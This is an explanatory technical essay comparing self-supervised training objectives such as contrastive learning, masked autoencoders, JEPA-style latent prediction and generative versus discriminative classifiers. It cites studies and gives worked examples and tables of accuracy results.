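After training, researchers discard the projection head and use h as the representation. Linear probes score more than 10 points higher on h than on z, because the loss pushes z to be the same for both views, which removes information about how they differ. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding random rotations to the alterations and training a classifier to identify which of four rotations a view had been given. The classifier was right 67.6% of the time from h and 25.6% from z, barely better than guessing.

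### The MAE's decoder

An MAE learns to restore the pixels of hidden patches. Its encoder, a transformer that treats patches as tokens, processes only the visible ones. The decoder then receives the encoder's vectors and, for each missing patch, a learned placeholder vector combined with the patch's position.

Researchers discard the decoder after training and run the encoder on whole photographs. The decoder matters for the same reason as SimCLR's projection head. A linear probe on ImageNet's 1,000 categories reached 65.5% accuracy when the decoder had one transformer block and 73.5% when it had eight. Kaiming He and colleagues explain that the last layers of such a network specialize in producing pixels. If the decoder is deep enough to do this, the encoder's output can stay more abstract. When they fine-tuned the encoder on labelled images, decoder depth made almost no difference (84.8%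 with one block and 84.9% with eight).

### What each loss rewards

SimCLR's loss is a version of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced:

L = −E { log ( f(x, c) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, c) ) }, with j running over N candidates.

Here c is one view and x is its partner, one of N candidates. The other N − 1 come from other photographs. The function f gives each pair a positive score, which in SimCLR is exp(sim/τ).

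The loss is the cross-entropy for a multiple-choice question: which candidate is the partner of c? If the answer is xᵢ, then xᵢ was drawn from p(x | c), and all the other candidates were drawn from p(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that xᵢ is the partner is

r(xᵢ, c) / Σⱼ r(xⱼ, c), where r(x, c) = p(x | c) / p(x) = p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)).

The loss is therefore lowest when f is proportional to r, or

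log f(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ] + constant.

The ratio compares how often two views occur together with how often they would by chance. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that the constant can differ for each c, because it cancels when the score is divided by the sum over candidates.

Suppose that the photographs show 1,024 equally common kinds of object, and that altering a photograph never changes the kind. When two views show the same kind, the ratio for this feature is (1/1,024) / (1/1,024)² = 1,024, which adds 6.9 to the ideal score. If the alteration sets the brightness of every view at random, the ratio for brightness is 1, which adds nothing to the score, however many pixels brightness affects. The ratio also does not depend on scale, so doubling the contrast of the background in every view would leave it unchanged.

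Squared error on pixels depends on scale, since doubling the contrast of a region quadruples its contribution to the loss. The best prediction for a hidden patch is the average of everything that could plausibly be there, and the model reduces its loss most by getting large, high-contrast areas right. Van den Oord and colleagues note that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label identifying one of 1,024 categories contains only 10 bits. A model that has to predict every detail therefore uses most of its capacity on information other than the category.

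However, a model that is better at the contrastive task does not always learn a better representation. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, a model using cosine similarity identified the right partner 87.8% of the time, and its linear probe reached 64.4% accuracy. A version that did not normalize the vectors' lengths identified the right partner 92.1% of the time, but its probe reached only 57.0%.

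### When there is room for one feature

A small example shows how the two losses can lead to different representations. Suppose each image consists of two independent numbers, an object feature with variance 1 and a background feature with variance 9. Altering an image leaves the object feature unchanged but gives the background feature a new value that has a correlation of 0.5 with the original. The model is linear and can keep only one feature.

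A reconstruction model has to predict the original image from the altered one. The variance a feature explains is the squared correlation between its altered and original values, multiplied by its variance. This is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 for the background and 1 × 1 = 1 for the object, so the model keeps the background.

A joint-embedding model compares two altered views of an image. To prevent collapse, the representation must have a fixed variance, so only the correlation between the views matters. That correlation is 1 for the object and 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) for the background, so the model keeps the object.

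| Correlation of altered background with original | Variance explained by background | Reconstruction keeps | Correlation of background between views | Joint embedding keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.29 | Background | 0.81 | Object |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | Background | 0.25 | Object |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | Object | 0.09 | Object |

Reconstruction switches to the object when the correlation falls below 1/3, because the background then explains less than 1.

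The example is a special case of a theorem by Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*. They study linear models of images with any number of useful and irrelevant features. The alteration adds random noise to the irrelevant features, with α² times their own variance. If it leaves the useful features intact, the model learns to discard the irrelevant ones, given unlimited data, under these conditions:

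- **Reconstruction:** α² > λ/s − 1
- **Joint embedding:** α² > 0

Here λ is the largest variance of any irrelevant feature and s is the smallest variance of any useful one. Reconstruction needs α² above 9/1 − 1 = 8, which means a correlation below 1/3. A correlation of 0.5 gives only α² = 3, which is too low. For joint embedding, any disturbance of the background is enough.

These thresholds remain even with infinitely many images. Supervised learning, by contrast, discards the irrelevant features given enough labelled images, however the images are altered. The limit version of data-dominance therefore fails for these models if only the amount of data grows. It does better if the model grows too, since a model with room for two features would keep both the object and the background under either objective.

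Reconstruction is sometimes the better choice. If the background had a variance of only 0.25, reconstruction would keep the object even if the images weren't altered. A joint-embedding model would still need the alteration, because without it the two views are identical and both features correlate perfectly across them. Van Assel and colleagues recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features are weak and little is known about which alterations are suitable.

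They also tested deep networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, with increasingly severe image corruption. They compared MAE with DINO and BYOL, two joint-embedding methods that train a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another view of the same image. The table shows linear-probe accuracy at the lowest and highest severity.

| Corruption | MAE | DINO | BYOL |
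|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 64.9 → 46.8 | 68.7 → 60.2 | 66.7 → 58.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 61.6 → 44.8 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 67.2 → 56.4 |
| Zoom blur | 64.1 → 51.3 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 70.1 → 63.8 |

MAE lost about a quarter of its accuracy on average, roughly twice as much as the other two. The theorem predicts this for strong irrelevant features, but joint-embedding methods usually blur their training images, which may have helped them with some of these corruptions. BYOL also used a convolutional network, while the other two used transformers.

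### Do image alterations belong to the data or the objective?

In joint embedding, the alterations determine what the model learns to ignore. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colors, and Chen and colleagues found that color histograms alone are enough to tell photographs apart. A model trained only on crops can therefore match views by color without learning much about objects. Random recoloring removes this shortcut, but it also means the loss pushes the model to discard color, which would make it worse at judging whether fruit is ripe. The photographs don't determine whether the model should ignore color, so a person has to decide.

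The alterations have different effects under different objectives, which one would not expect if they were only data. Increasing the strength of recoloring from one eighth to full raised SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. Adding recoloring to He et al.'s MAE lowered its linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 71.9%. One could still count the alterations as data, since a program could save all the altered copies to disk before training. This describes supervised learning fairly well, where the copies serve as additional labelled examples.

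Mirror images are an even clearer case. Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, trained a diffusion model to generate an image from only a photograph's representation. When the representation came from a joint-embedding model, the object sometimes faced the opposite way from the photograph. When it came from MAE, the object always faced the original way. Both kinds of model are trained on mirrored images, since the usual MAE recipe also flips photographs at random. But MAE has to reconstruct the image it was given, so its representation must include which way the object faces. A joint-embedding model has to give a photograph and its mirror image similar vectors, so it learns to discard the direction.

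For joint embedding, then, the alterations are part of the objective, because they define which inputs must match. The model could not be trained on a folder of altered copies without a record of which copies belong together. In MAE training, cropping and flipping are closer to additional data, while masking is part of the objective. Hiding 75% of a photograph in large blocks instead of scattered patches reduced MAE's linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 63.9%. Xie and Alanwar (2026) found in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* that the choice of mask changed accuracy on ImageNet-100 by up to 7 points when the model predicted pixels, and by up to 25 when it predicted representations, as JEPA does.

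This makes it impossible to compare the objectives on identical inputs. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained several kinds of model on the same small image collection but left out recoloring for MAE, because it can interfere with predicting pixels. Using no alterations would be just as unfair, because contrastive training would have two identical views and nothing to learn from them, while MAE still reached 65.7% without alterations.

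### Why reconstruction learns useful features late

The two-feature example assumes that the background varies more than the object. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether this holds for real images. They split images into principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much of the pixel variance they explain. They trained classifiers on versions of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, filtered to keep only some of the components. Accuracy was 45% with only the top components, which hold 90% of the variance, and 55% with only the bottom components, which hold 20%.

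Autoencoders, networks that compress an image and restore it, learned the top components first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly, so the features most useful for recognition came last. This could explain why MAE needs such long training. Its linear-probe accuracy was still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, whereas MoCo v3, a contrastive method, levelled off after 300.

Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten categories, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The added loss used labels, so the two autoencoders in a pair did not learn from the same information. But the result shows that a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a representation is useful.

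How much the choice of objective matters depends on the images. For handwritten digits and other pictures without backgrounds, the features that help with reconstruction are largely the ones that help with classification. The mismatch grows with busier backgrounds, higher resolution and more categories.

Masking reduces the mismatch. Balestriero and LeCun credit it with raising MAE's accuracy on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. However, the best size for the masked patches varied between datasets, and some masks were harmful for digits. They also prove that in linear models, adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every feature does not help.

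This seems to contradict Van Assel and colleagues, whose alterations also add Gaussian noise and do help. But the noise in their theorem is concentrated on the irrelevant features, which requires knowing what those features are. In the two-feature example, noise of variance v is added to both features, so the background explains 81/(9 + v) and the object explains 1/(1 + v). The background explains more for every v, so reconstruction never switches to the object.

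### Comparing trained models layer by layer

Shekhar and colleagues compared transformers of the same size trained on ImageNet with MoCo v3, DINO or MAE. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures whether images with similar representations in one layer also have similar representations in another. MoCo v3 and DINO, the two joint-embedding models, were very similar except in the last three of their 12 blocks. MAE differed from both starting in the early layers. Its first quarter resembled the first half of the other models, and its remaining layers resembled their second half. The differences were largest in the attention and normalization layers.

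They also compared transformers with convolutional networks. A joint-embedding transformer was more similar to a joint-embedding convolutional network than to a reconstruction transformer. The pattern was weaker for reconstruction and appeared only in comparisons between layers at different depths. Betker's claim that architecture matters little holds up fairly well here, but the training data cannot explain why the models differ, because they all trained on ImageNet.

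Linear probes on ImageNet categories gave these results:

| Model | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| MAE | 67.7% | 70.1% |

MAE spreads information about categories over many layers, while the joint-embedding models concentrate it in the last one. But giving the probe access to every layer closed only about a quarter of the gap between MAE and DINO. A deeper, nonlinear probe on MAE's last layer gained 1.3 points.

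The ranking changed when the task was to locate objects in a photograph. With frozen encoders, average precision was 30.3 for MAE and 28.8 for MoCo v3. MAE was better at finding small objects and slightly worse at finding large ones. DINO in its usual form beat both. When Shekhar and colleagues removed the small additional crops that DINO normally trains on, it scored 30.0, slightly below MAE, so changing only the alterations changed which objective did better.

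### Shape and texture

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares MoCo v3 with SimMIM, which predicts masked pixels as MAE does but has no deep decoder. In the later layers of MoCo v3, nearly every patch attended to the same region, usually the outline of the main object. In SimMIM, patches attended mostly to neighbors and to patches that looked similar. MoCo v3 was therefore good at distinguishing images but poor at distinguishing patches within an image.

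The models also made different mistakes. When Park and colleagues tested them on photographs with altered textures, MoCo v3 relied more on shape than even a supervised model did, while SimMIM relied more on texture. Adding fine-grained noise to the photographs hurt SimMIM considerably more than MoCo v3.

Masking may be why SimMIM doesn't neglect fine texture. Balestriero and LeCun's results might lead one to expect that it would, because the components that explain most of the variance in photographs are generally broad, smooth patterns. But the autoencoders in which they observed the order of learning were not masked, while SimMIM has to predict hidden patches from the details around them. He and colleagues also found fine detail useful. When their MAE had to predict only the largest principal components of each patch, its linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3%.

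Park and colleagues then trained models on a weighted sum of the two losses. Some of these models beat both MoCo v3 and SimMIM, with linear probes and after fine-tuning. In those models, adding a second loss helped without any new images, which suggests that what a model learns depends on the objective as well as the images. With a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive loss, the early layers behaved like SimMIM's and the later ones like MoCo v3's.

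### What fine-tuning changes

Joint-embedding models do better than reconstruction models on linear probes because their information about categories is easy to read out. Fine-tuning can reverse this ranking. When He and colleagues trained only the last block of their MAE along with the classifier, its accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%, passing MoCo v3. The table shows the results of fine-tuning the whole encoder.

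| Task and model size | MoCo v3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, base | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet categories, large | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Locating objects, base | 47.9 | 50.3 |
| Locating objects, large | 49.3 | 53.3 |

MAE's lead is larger in the larger model on both tasks, whereas the limit version of data-dominance predicts the opposite. MAE training took 1,600 passes through the data and MoCo v3 training took 300, but training the large models took about the same time on the same hardware (31 hours for MAE and 36 for MoCo v3).

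Fine-tuning also makes the models' representations more alike. Shekhar and colleagues found that a fine-tuned MAE closely resembled a MoCo v3 model that had not been fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, the MAE's last layer contained all the category information that a linear probe could use, and it no longer encoded which way an object faced. The attention layers, which had differed most between the two objectives, became the most similar. Fine-tuning both models on the same task adds labels and replaces the training loss, so it is unclear how much of the convergence comes from the labels and how much from the shared objective.

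### Tests from 2026

Two newer studies trained recent versions of these methods on shared image sets outside ImageNet. In *Pretext Matters*, Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 4.7 million ultrasound frames and, separately, on 5 million patches of tissue slides. DINOv3, a successor of DINO, did better than MAE on all 13 diagnostic and recognition tasks, as measured by AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation.

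| Task | MAE | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound: identifying the organ | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Ultrasound: breast tumors | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| Ultrasound: gallbladder lesions | 66.2 | 80.0 |
| Ultrasound: fatty liver | 65.9 | 86.7 |
| Tissue: prostate cancer grade | 81.9 | 87.0 |
| Tissue: breast cancer subtype | 49.2 | 65.2 |
| Tissue: ovarian cancer subtype | 73.5 | 92.0 |

Ultrasound images are noisy, so by Van Assel and colleagues' theorem, reconstruction should do worse on them. But Ivezić and colleagues always kept the encoders frozen, which puts MAE at a disadvantage on ordinary photographs too. They also used each method's published settings without tuning them for medical images. And part of DINOv3's loss involves predicting representations of masked patches, so it is not a pure joint-embedding method.

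Englert and Dubbelman (2026) matched the conditions more closely in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*. They trained the same transformer encoder on the Kinetics-700 video collection for 80,000 updates with each objective, then tested the frozen encoders on tasks ranging from classification to estimating camera position. An objective modelled on DINOv2 did best overall. Adding reconstruction of masked video clips to that objective substantially improved classification and the labelling of image regions, but made object tracking and camera position estimates worse.

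Englert and Dubbelman limit their conclusions to this training budget. The original MAE trained for about 500,000 updates, and reconstruction models keep improving long after contrastive ones have levelled off. With longer training, reconstruction might catch up, much as masked language models overtook causal ones after a slow start. The amount of computation per update also differs, because an MAE encoder processes a quarter of each image, while a DINO-style model processes several views of it.

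## Predicting representations instead of pixels or words

A masked autoencoder has to predict every pixel of a hidden patch, including details that nobody could infer from the rest of the picture. A joint-embedding model avoids this, but people have to choose image alterations that remove the right information. Predictive-embedding objectives try to avoid both problems by having the model predict the representation of the hidden part.

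### One training step

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues studied V-JEPA, the video version of JEPA. As in the image version, a predictor uses the context encoder's vectors for the visible parts to predict the target encoder's vectors for the hidden parts. The input is a 16-frame clip, about three seconds long, divided into 1,568 patches, each covering 16 × 16 pixels and two frames. Training hides large blocks of the picture throughout the clip, and the loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual vectors.

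After each step, the target encoder's new weights are

α · (its old weights) + (1 − α) · (the context encoder's weights),

where α rises from 0.998 to 1 during training.

The targets therefore depend on what the encoders have learned. If the predictor cannot infer how leaves will move in the wind, encoders that omit the leaves will give a lower loss, whereas pixel targets always include them.

### Collapse and two ways to prevent it

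An encoder that gave every input the same vector would bring this loss to zero. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) call this complete collapse, as opposed to dimensional collapse, in which the vectors vary in only a few of the available directions. Giving every input the same vector doesn't work for pixel reconstruction, because two different photographs have different pixels whatever the encoder does.

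The slowly updated target encoder is one remedy. Because the gradient doesn't reach it, no training step can lower the loss directly by making the targets more alike. Identical vectors would still give a loss of zero, so this makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. Garrido and colleagues planned V-JEPA's learning rate schedule for 112,500 steps but stopped training after 90,000, because the encoders can partly collapse when the learning rate becomes very small.

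The other remedy is to add a penalty for collapse to the loss. LeJEPA uses a penalty called SIGReg, which is lowest when the vectors form an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing this in hundreds of dimensions at once would take a lot of computation, so each training step picks random directions, projects the vectors onto them, and compares the values with a standard bell curve. Complete collapse produces a single value in every direction, and dimensional collapse produces too little spread in some of them.

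Checking only the mean and variance would miss some faults. For example, the vectors might form an X in two dimensions, with the second coordinate always equal to the first or its negative. Each coordinate can follow a bell curve, and the two can be uncorrelated. But when SIGReg projects the vectors onto one arm of the X, half of them land on zero, so the projected values don't form a bell curve.

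The full loss is

L = (1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · SIGReg,

and Balestriero and LeCun recommend λ = 0.05. They chose the Gaussian because they could prove, under certain conditions, that it minimizes the worst-case error of simple classifiers trained on the vectors when nobody knows the later task in advance.

With this penalty, LeJEPA needs neither a slow target encoder nor a predictor. Earlier image models fell to chance-level accuracy without them. LeJEPA pulls the vector for each of several crops of a photograph toward the average vector of the largest crops, so it is closer to a joint-embedding method than to V-JEPA.

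The table compares LeJEPA with I-JEPA, the image version of JEPA, which uses a slowly updated target encoder. Both were trained on ImageNet, and each score is the average accuracy across eight other image collections.

| Labelled examples per category | LeJEPA | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| 10 | 61.0% | 60.5% |
| All | 79.5% | 78.5% |

The averages are close, although LeJEPA used a network half as large and a third as many passes through the photographs. The two methods also differ in how they choose and compare parts of an image, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguard.

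### Which features a model learns first

Section by section, the evidence on images has suggested that pixel reconstruction favors features with high variance. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, worked out how predicting representations changes this in linear networks. The model receives an input x, such as one frame of a video, and has to predict a related input y, such as the next frame. If W is an encoder with L layers and V is a one-layer decoder or predictor, the losses are

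- **Reconstruction:** ½ E ‖V W x − y‖²
- **Latent prediction:** ½ E ‖V W x − W y‖², with no gradient through W y

Each feature has a variance σ² in x and a covariance c between x and y. Its regression coefficient, ρ = c/σ², measures how well its value in x predicts its value in y. Neither model learns a feature that has high variance but no covariance between frames, such as random flicker. The objectives differ on features that vary a lot and are only partly predictable.

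Let s be the strength with which the encoder represents a feature. Littwin and colleagues show that, for suitable starting weights, s changes during training at these rates:

- **Reconstruction:** ds/dt = c · (s^(2 − 1/L) − s³/ρ)
- **Latent prediction:** ds/dt = c · (s^(3 − 1/L) − s³/ρ)

The equations differ in one exponent. Growth stops when the two bracketed terms are equal, which happens at ρ^(L/(L+1)) for reconstruction and at ρ^L for latent prediction.

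Suppose an object feature has variance 1 and stays the same from one frame to the next, so that c = 1 and ρ = 1. A background feature has variance 3 and a correlation of 0.5 between frames, so that c = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5. For an encoder with five layers and a starting strength of 0.001, the equations give these results:

| | Reconstruction | Latent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learned first | Background | Object |
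| Time to learn background, relative to object | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Final strength of object | 1 | 1 |
| Final strength of background | 0.56 | 0.03 |

"Time to learn" means the time to reach half the final strength. Under reconstruction, it depends almost entirely on the covariance, which is larger for the background. Under latent prediction, a low regression coefficient adds a delay, which here is long enough to reverse the order.

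Covariance still affects the order in which latent prediction learns features. If the background had a variance of 9, as in the earlier two-feature example, both models would learn it first. But its final strength under latent prediction would be only 0.03, because final strength depends on ρ and not on variance. The difference between the objectives also depends on the architecture. With a single layer, the background's final strength under latent prediction would be 0.5 instead of 0.03.

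In this setting, more data and longer training do not make the two models converge, contrary to the limit version of data-dominance. A linear probe could still recover a weak feature by giving it a large weight, but the feature would barely affect a search based on vector similarity.

The proof assumes that features do not mix with one another, and Littwin and colleagues expect real data to violate this assumption substantially. Simulations with ordinary random starting weights produced the same order of learning, but they also used linear networks and artificial data. A preference for predictable features can also be harmful. A channel logo that never moves is perfectly predictable from one frame to the next, but it carries little information about the rest of the video.

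### Measuring surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look. Garrido and colleagues adapted this method to V-JEPA. They showed it pairs of videos that differed in one event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and either reappears or vanishes.

V-JEPA encoded a few frames and predicted the representations of the next frames. The researchers measured surprise as the distance between these predictions and the target encoder's representations of the actual frames. They repeated this along the video, averaged the distances, and counted V-JEPA as correct on a pair if the impossible video had the higher average. V-JEPA received no training for this task.

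V-JEPA was correct for 98% of the pairs in IntPhys and 66% in GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and 62% in InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. Chance is 50%. InfLevel-lab is difficult partly because two of its three tests depend on an earlier scene, such as one showing whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA can only process a few seconds of video at a time.

Performance also varied with the type of event. Smaller V-JEPA models identified violations of object permanence in IntPhys 85.7% of the time, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks. They did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other.

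The researchers gave the same tests to VideoMAEv2, which predicts hidden pixels, and to Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal language models from 2024. All three scored only slightly above untrained networks. The researchers measured VideoMAEv2's surprise in the same way, but used its error in predicting pixels. The language models cannot produce such a measure, so they were asked which of the two videos was impossible. Gemini declined to choose in 10 to 15% of cases, which counted as errors.

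None of these models trained on the same videos as V-JEPA, and the language models were much larger and trained mainly on text. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of V-JEPA's lead came from its objective. The surprise measure may also have disadvantaged VideoMAEv2, because errors in predicting texture or lighting could hide the error caused by a missing ball. The researchers chose the number of context frames that gave each model its best score on each test, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

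Garrido and colleagues kept the videos the same when they compared three ways of hiding parts of a clip. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by about 5 points and the score on ordinary video classification by about 20. Hiding the last quarter of each clip as well as the blocks made V-JEPA slightly worse, even though the test also required predicting the future. All three versions predicted representations, so the comparison doesn't show how predicting pixels would change the results.

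Changing the videos had a larger effect. V-JEPA scored close to chance when it trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something. It did better with clips of human activities, and best with instructional videos. The instructional collection contains 15 years of video, compared with three months for the other two combined, but its size does not explain the result. When V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of instructional videos, with the same amount of computation, it was still correct more than 70% of the time for every type of event in IntPhys.

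This is evidence for the comparative version of data-dominance, at least when the objectives being compared use different masks but predict the same kind of target. Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in an abstract representation space is the key to V-JEPA's success. Testing that would require training a pixel model on the same videos, and they acknowledge that their results do not rule out such a model learning intuitive physics.

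### Adding latent prediction to a language model

A model that only predicts representations cannot write text, because it produces vectors instead of words. LLM-JEPA, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore keeps next-token prediction and adds a second loss term. According to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), the model receives two versions of the same content, such as a description of a program and the program's code, and learns to predict the representation of one from that of the other.

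According to the survey, LLM-JEPA clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning with Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The tasks included writing search patterns and database queries from descriptions and solving school mathematics problems. The method is hard to use for general pretraining because most text, unlike the data for these tasks, doesn't come in suitable pairs. Someone also has to decide which texts count as two versions of the same content, much as people choose the alterations in joint embedding.

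Close agreement between the two representations need not make a model's predictions accurate or stable, as Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) point out in *ER-JEPA*. Their version stores training pairs in a memory and retrieves relevant ones at each step as additional examples for both loss terms. It did better than LLM-JEPA on the same three kinds of task and on general-knowledge questions. But the memory also changes how often the model trains on each pair, so the improvement does not come from a new objective alone.

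### One entity in two places

LLM-JEPA links two texts that people have already paired. Wang and Sun instead used latent prediction to link the two roles an entity can play in a fact. When a transformer processes "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", it represents Tom Smith in its lower layers as it reads his name, and Mary Stone in its upper layers as the answer it is about to give. When a later question begins with "Mary Stone", the model represents her in the lower layers instead. Wang and Sun suspect that the reversal curse arises because nothing in training makes these two representations of Mary Stone match.

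To test this, Wang and Sun first replaced the name of each entity and relation with a single trainable vector. The training data stated all facts about one group of entities in both directions, and facts about a second group in only one. The models then had to reverse the facts about the second group. They were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct entity always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Standard transformers that learned to predict the second entity of each fact scored between 0.81 and 0.98.

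This seems to conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose transformer failed to reverse facts even though each entity was a single token. But their training data contained only 140 pairs in both orders, while Wang and Sun's smallest dataset had 2,500 entities whose facts appeared in both directions. Wang and Sun also trained for up to three million steps.

The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, and let ten entities share each token. Standard transformers trained to predict the names now reversed none of the facts correctly, regardless of the models' depth.

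### Predicting the entity instead of its name

Wang and Sun's alternative divides the network into two parts. The lower layers, called the recognition module, turn a name into a vector. The upper layers, called the semantic module, use the vectors for "Tom Smith" and "wife" to predict the vector for "Mary Stone", which is the same vector the recognition module computes when her name is the input. The contrastive loss requires the prediction to be closer to her vector than to those of other entities and relations in the batch, which also prevents collapse.

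The table shows mean reciprocal ranks on reversed facts, averaged over three training runs.

| Layers in recognition module | Same number of semantic layers | Three times as many | Six times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.594 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.565 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.371 | 0.230 |

The standard models' 0% is the share of exact answers, so these scores are not directly comparable with it. But with about 80,000 entities to choose from, even 0.230 is far above chance.

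The decline with depth is a serious problem, since large language models have dozens of layers. Wang and Sun attribute it to entanglement, meaning that training on one entity also changes the representations of others. Suppose a layer computes the vectors a and b for two entities from the activations α and β, using shared weights. If a training step includes both entities, it changes a by

Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b.

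The first term is the change in a due directly to the loss. The second is a side effect of training on b and is larger when the activations overlap more, as they might for "Tom Smith" and "Tom Stone". In line with this, the scores of some deeper models fell almost to zero when 20 entities shared each token instead of 10.

Making the layers wider helped only a little. Replacing part of the recognition module with a memory layer, which in effect stores a separate vector for each name, helped much more. But standard transformers with memory layers still failed to reverse facts, so in these experiments separating the names was not enough without changing the objective.

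Wang and Sun also tested whether reversal helps with reasoning. From "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", a model should learn that Z equals 8. It can find the sum from the stored facts, but must then attach the result to Z. Their model with memory layers reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718 on these single-step problems, while standard transformers failed. On longer problems with up to about 6,500 facts, it did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts. But it had been trained specifically on this kind of problem, and the test used only 20 problems of each size.

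The design is harder to apply to ordinary text. It requires the start and end of each name to be marked, and people supplied those markings in these experiments. The memory layer also treats each name as a different entity, which would make it harder to learn that "Mary Stone" and "Tom Smith's wife" are the same person. The models also had plenty of examples of how each relation reverses, because many other facts appeared in both directions.

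Wang and Sun argue that masked training and reversed copies do not solve the underlying problem, because a model can still store the two directions separately. Their design ties together the two representations of an entity, but a high score on reversed questions does not prove that the model stores each fact only once. Comparing the model's activations for a fact and its reverse, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did for masked models, would test this more directly.

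## Different losses on the same labelled examples

The objectives compared so far differ mostly in whether the model predicts words, pixels or vectors. In many datasets, each example also has a label, such as the hair color in a photograph or a toxicity score for a sentence. Developers can build several losses from the same labels, and the choice of loss affects how the trained model behaves.

### Why reinforcement learning is not a clean case

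After pretraining, developers often train language models by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes −log p(y | x) for a question x and a fixed answer y. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the loss for each one is −A(x, y) · log p(y | x), where A is higher for answers that earn more reward.

Training on the same examples with different losses can produce very different results. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions. Fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model raised accuracy on such questions by 11.1 points but lowered accuracy on other tasks by 38.5 points on average. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the questions by 14.6 points without lowering it on the other tasks.

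But only the questions were the same in this comparison, and the different answers seem to explain the result. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model only on its own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, and it forgot roughly as little as with full reinforcement learning. When they penalized wrong answers but took all the answers from outside the model, it forgot roughly as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning preserved old skills as well as reinforcement learning did. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting if the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. Comparing reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not show what a different loss does to the same data.

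### Two ways to train a classifier

A discriminative classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, and its loss is −log p(y | x). A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label, and its loss is −log p(x | y). For text, this is the next-token loss with the label placed before the first token. To classify an input, a generative classifier computes p(x | y) for each possible label and chooses the label with the highest p(x | y) · p(y), which is proportional to p(y | x) by Bayes' rule.

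*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares how discriminative and generative classifiers handle misleading cues. In one of its datasets, CelebA, the task is to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. Very few of the blond people are men, so a discriminative model can classify most of the photographs by gender. Its loss raises the score of the correct label in proportion to 1 − p(y | x). Once the model is 99% confident in the correct label, this push is a fiftieth of what it was at 50%, so further training does little to teach it about hair. It can then memorize the few blond men. A generative model has to account for the whole photograph, including the hair, however well it has learned to recognize gender.

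Li and colleagues saw this difference in the gradients of models trained to detect toxic comments. The discriminative model's gradient on examples where the shortcut worked quickly fell to almost zero. The generative model's gradients were similar with and without the shortcut and grew slightly during training.

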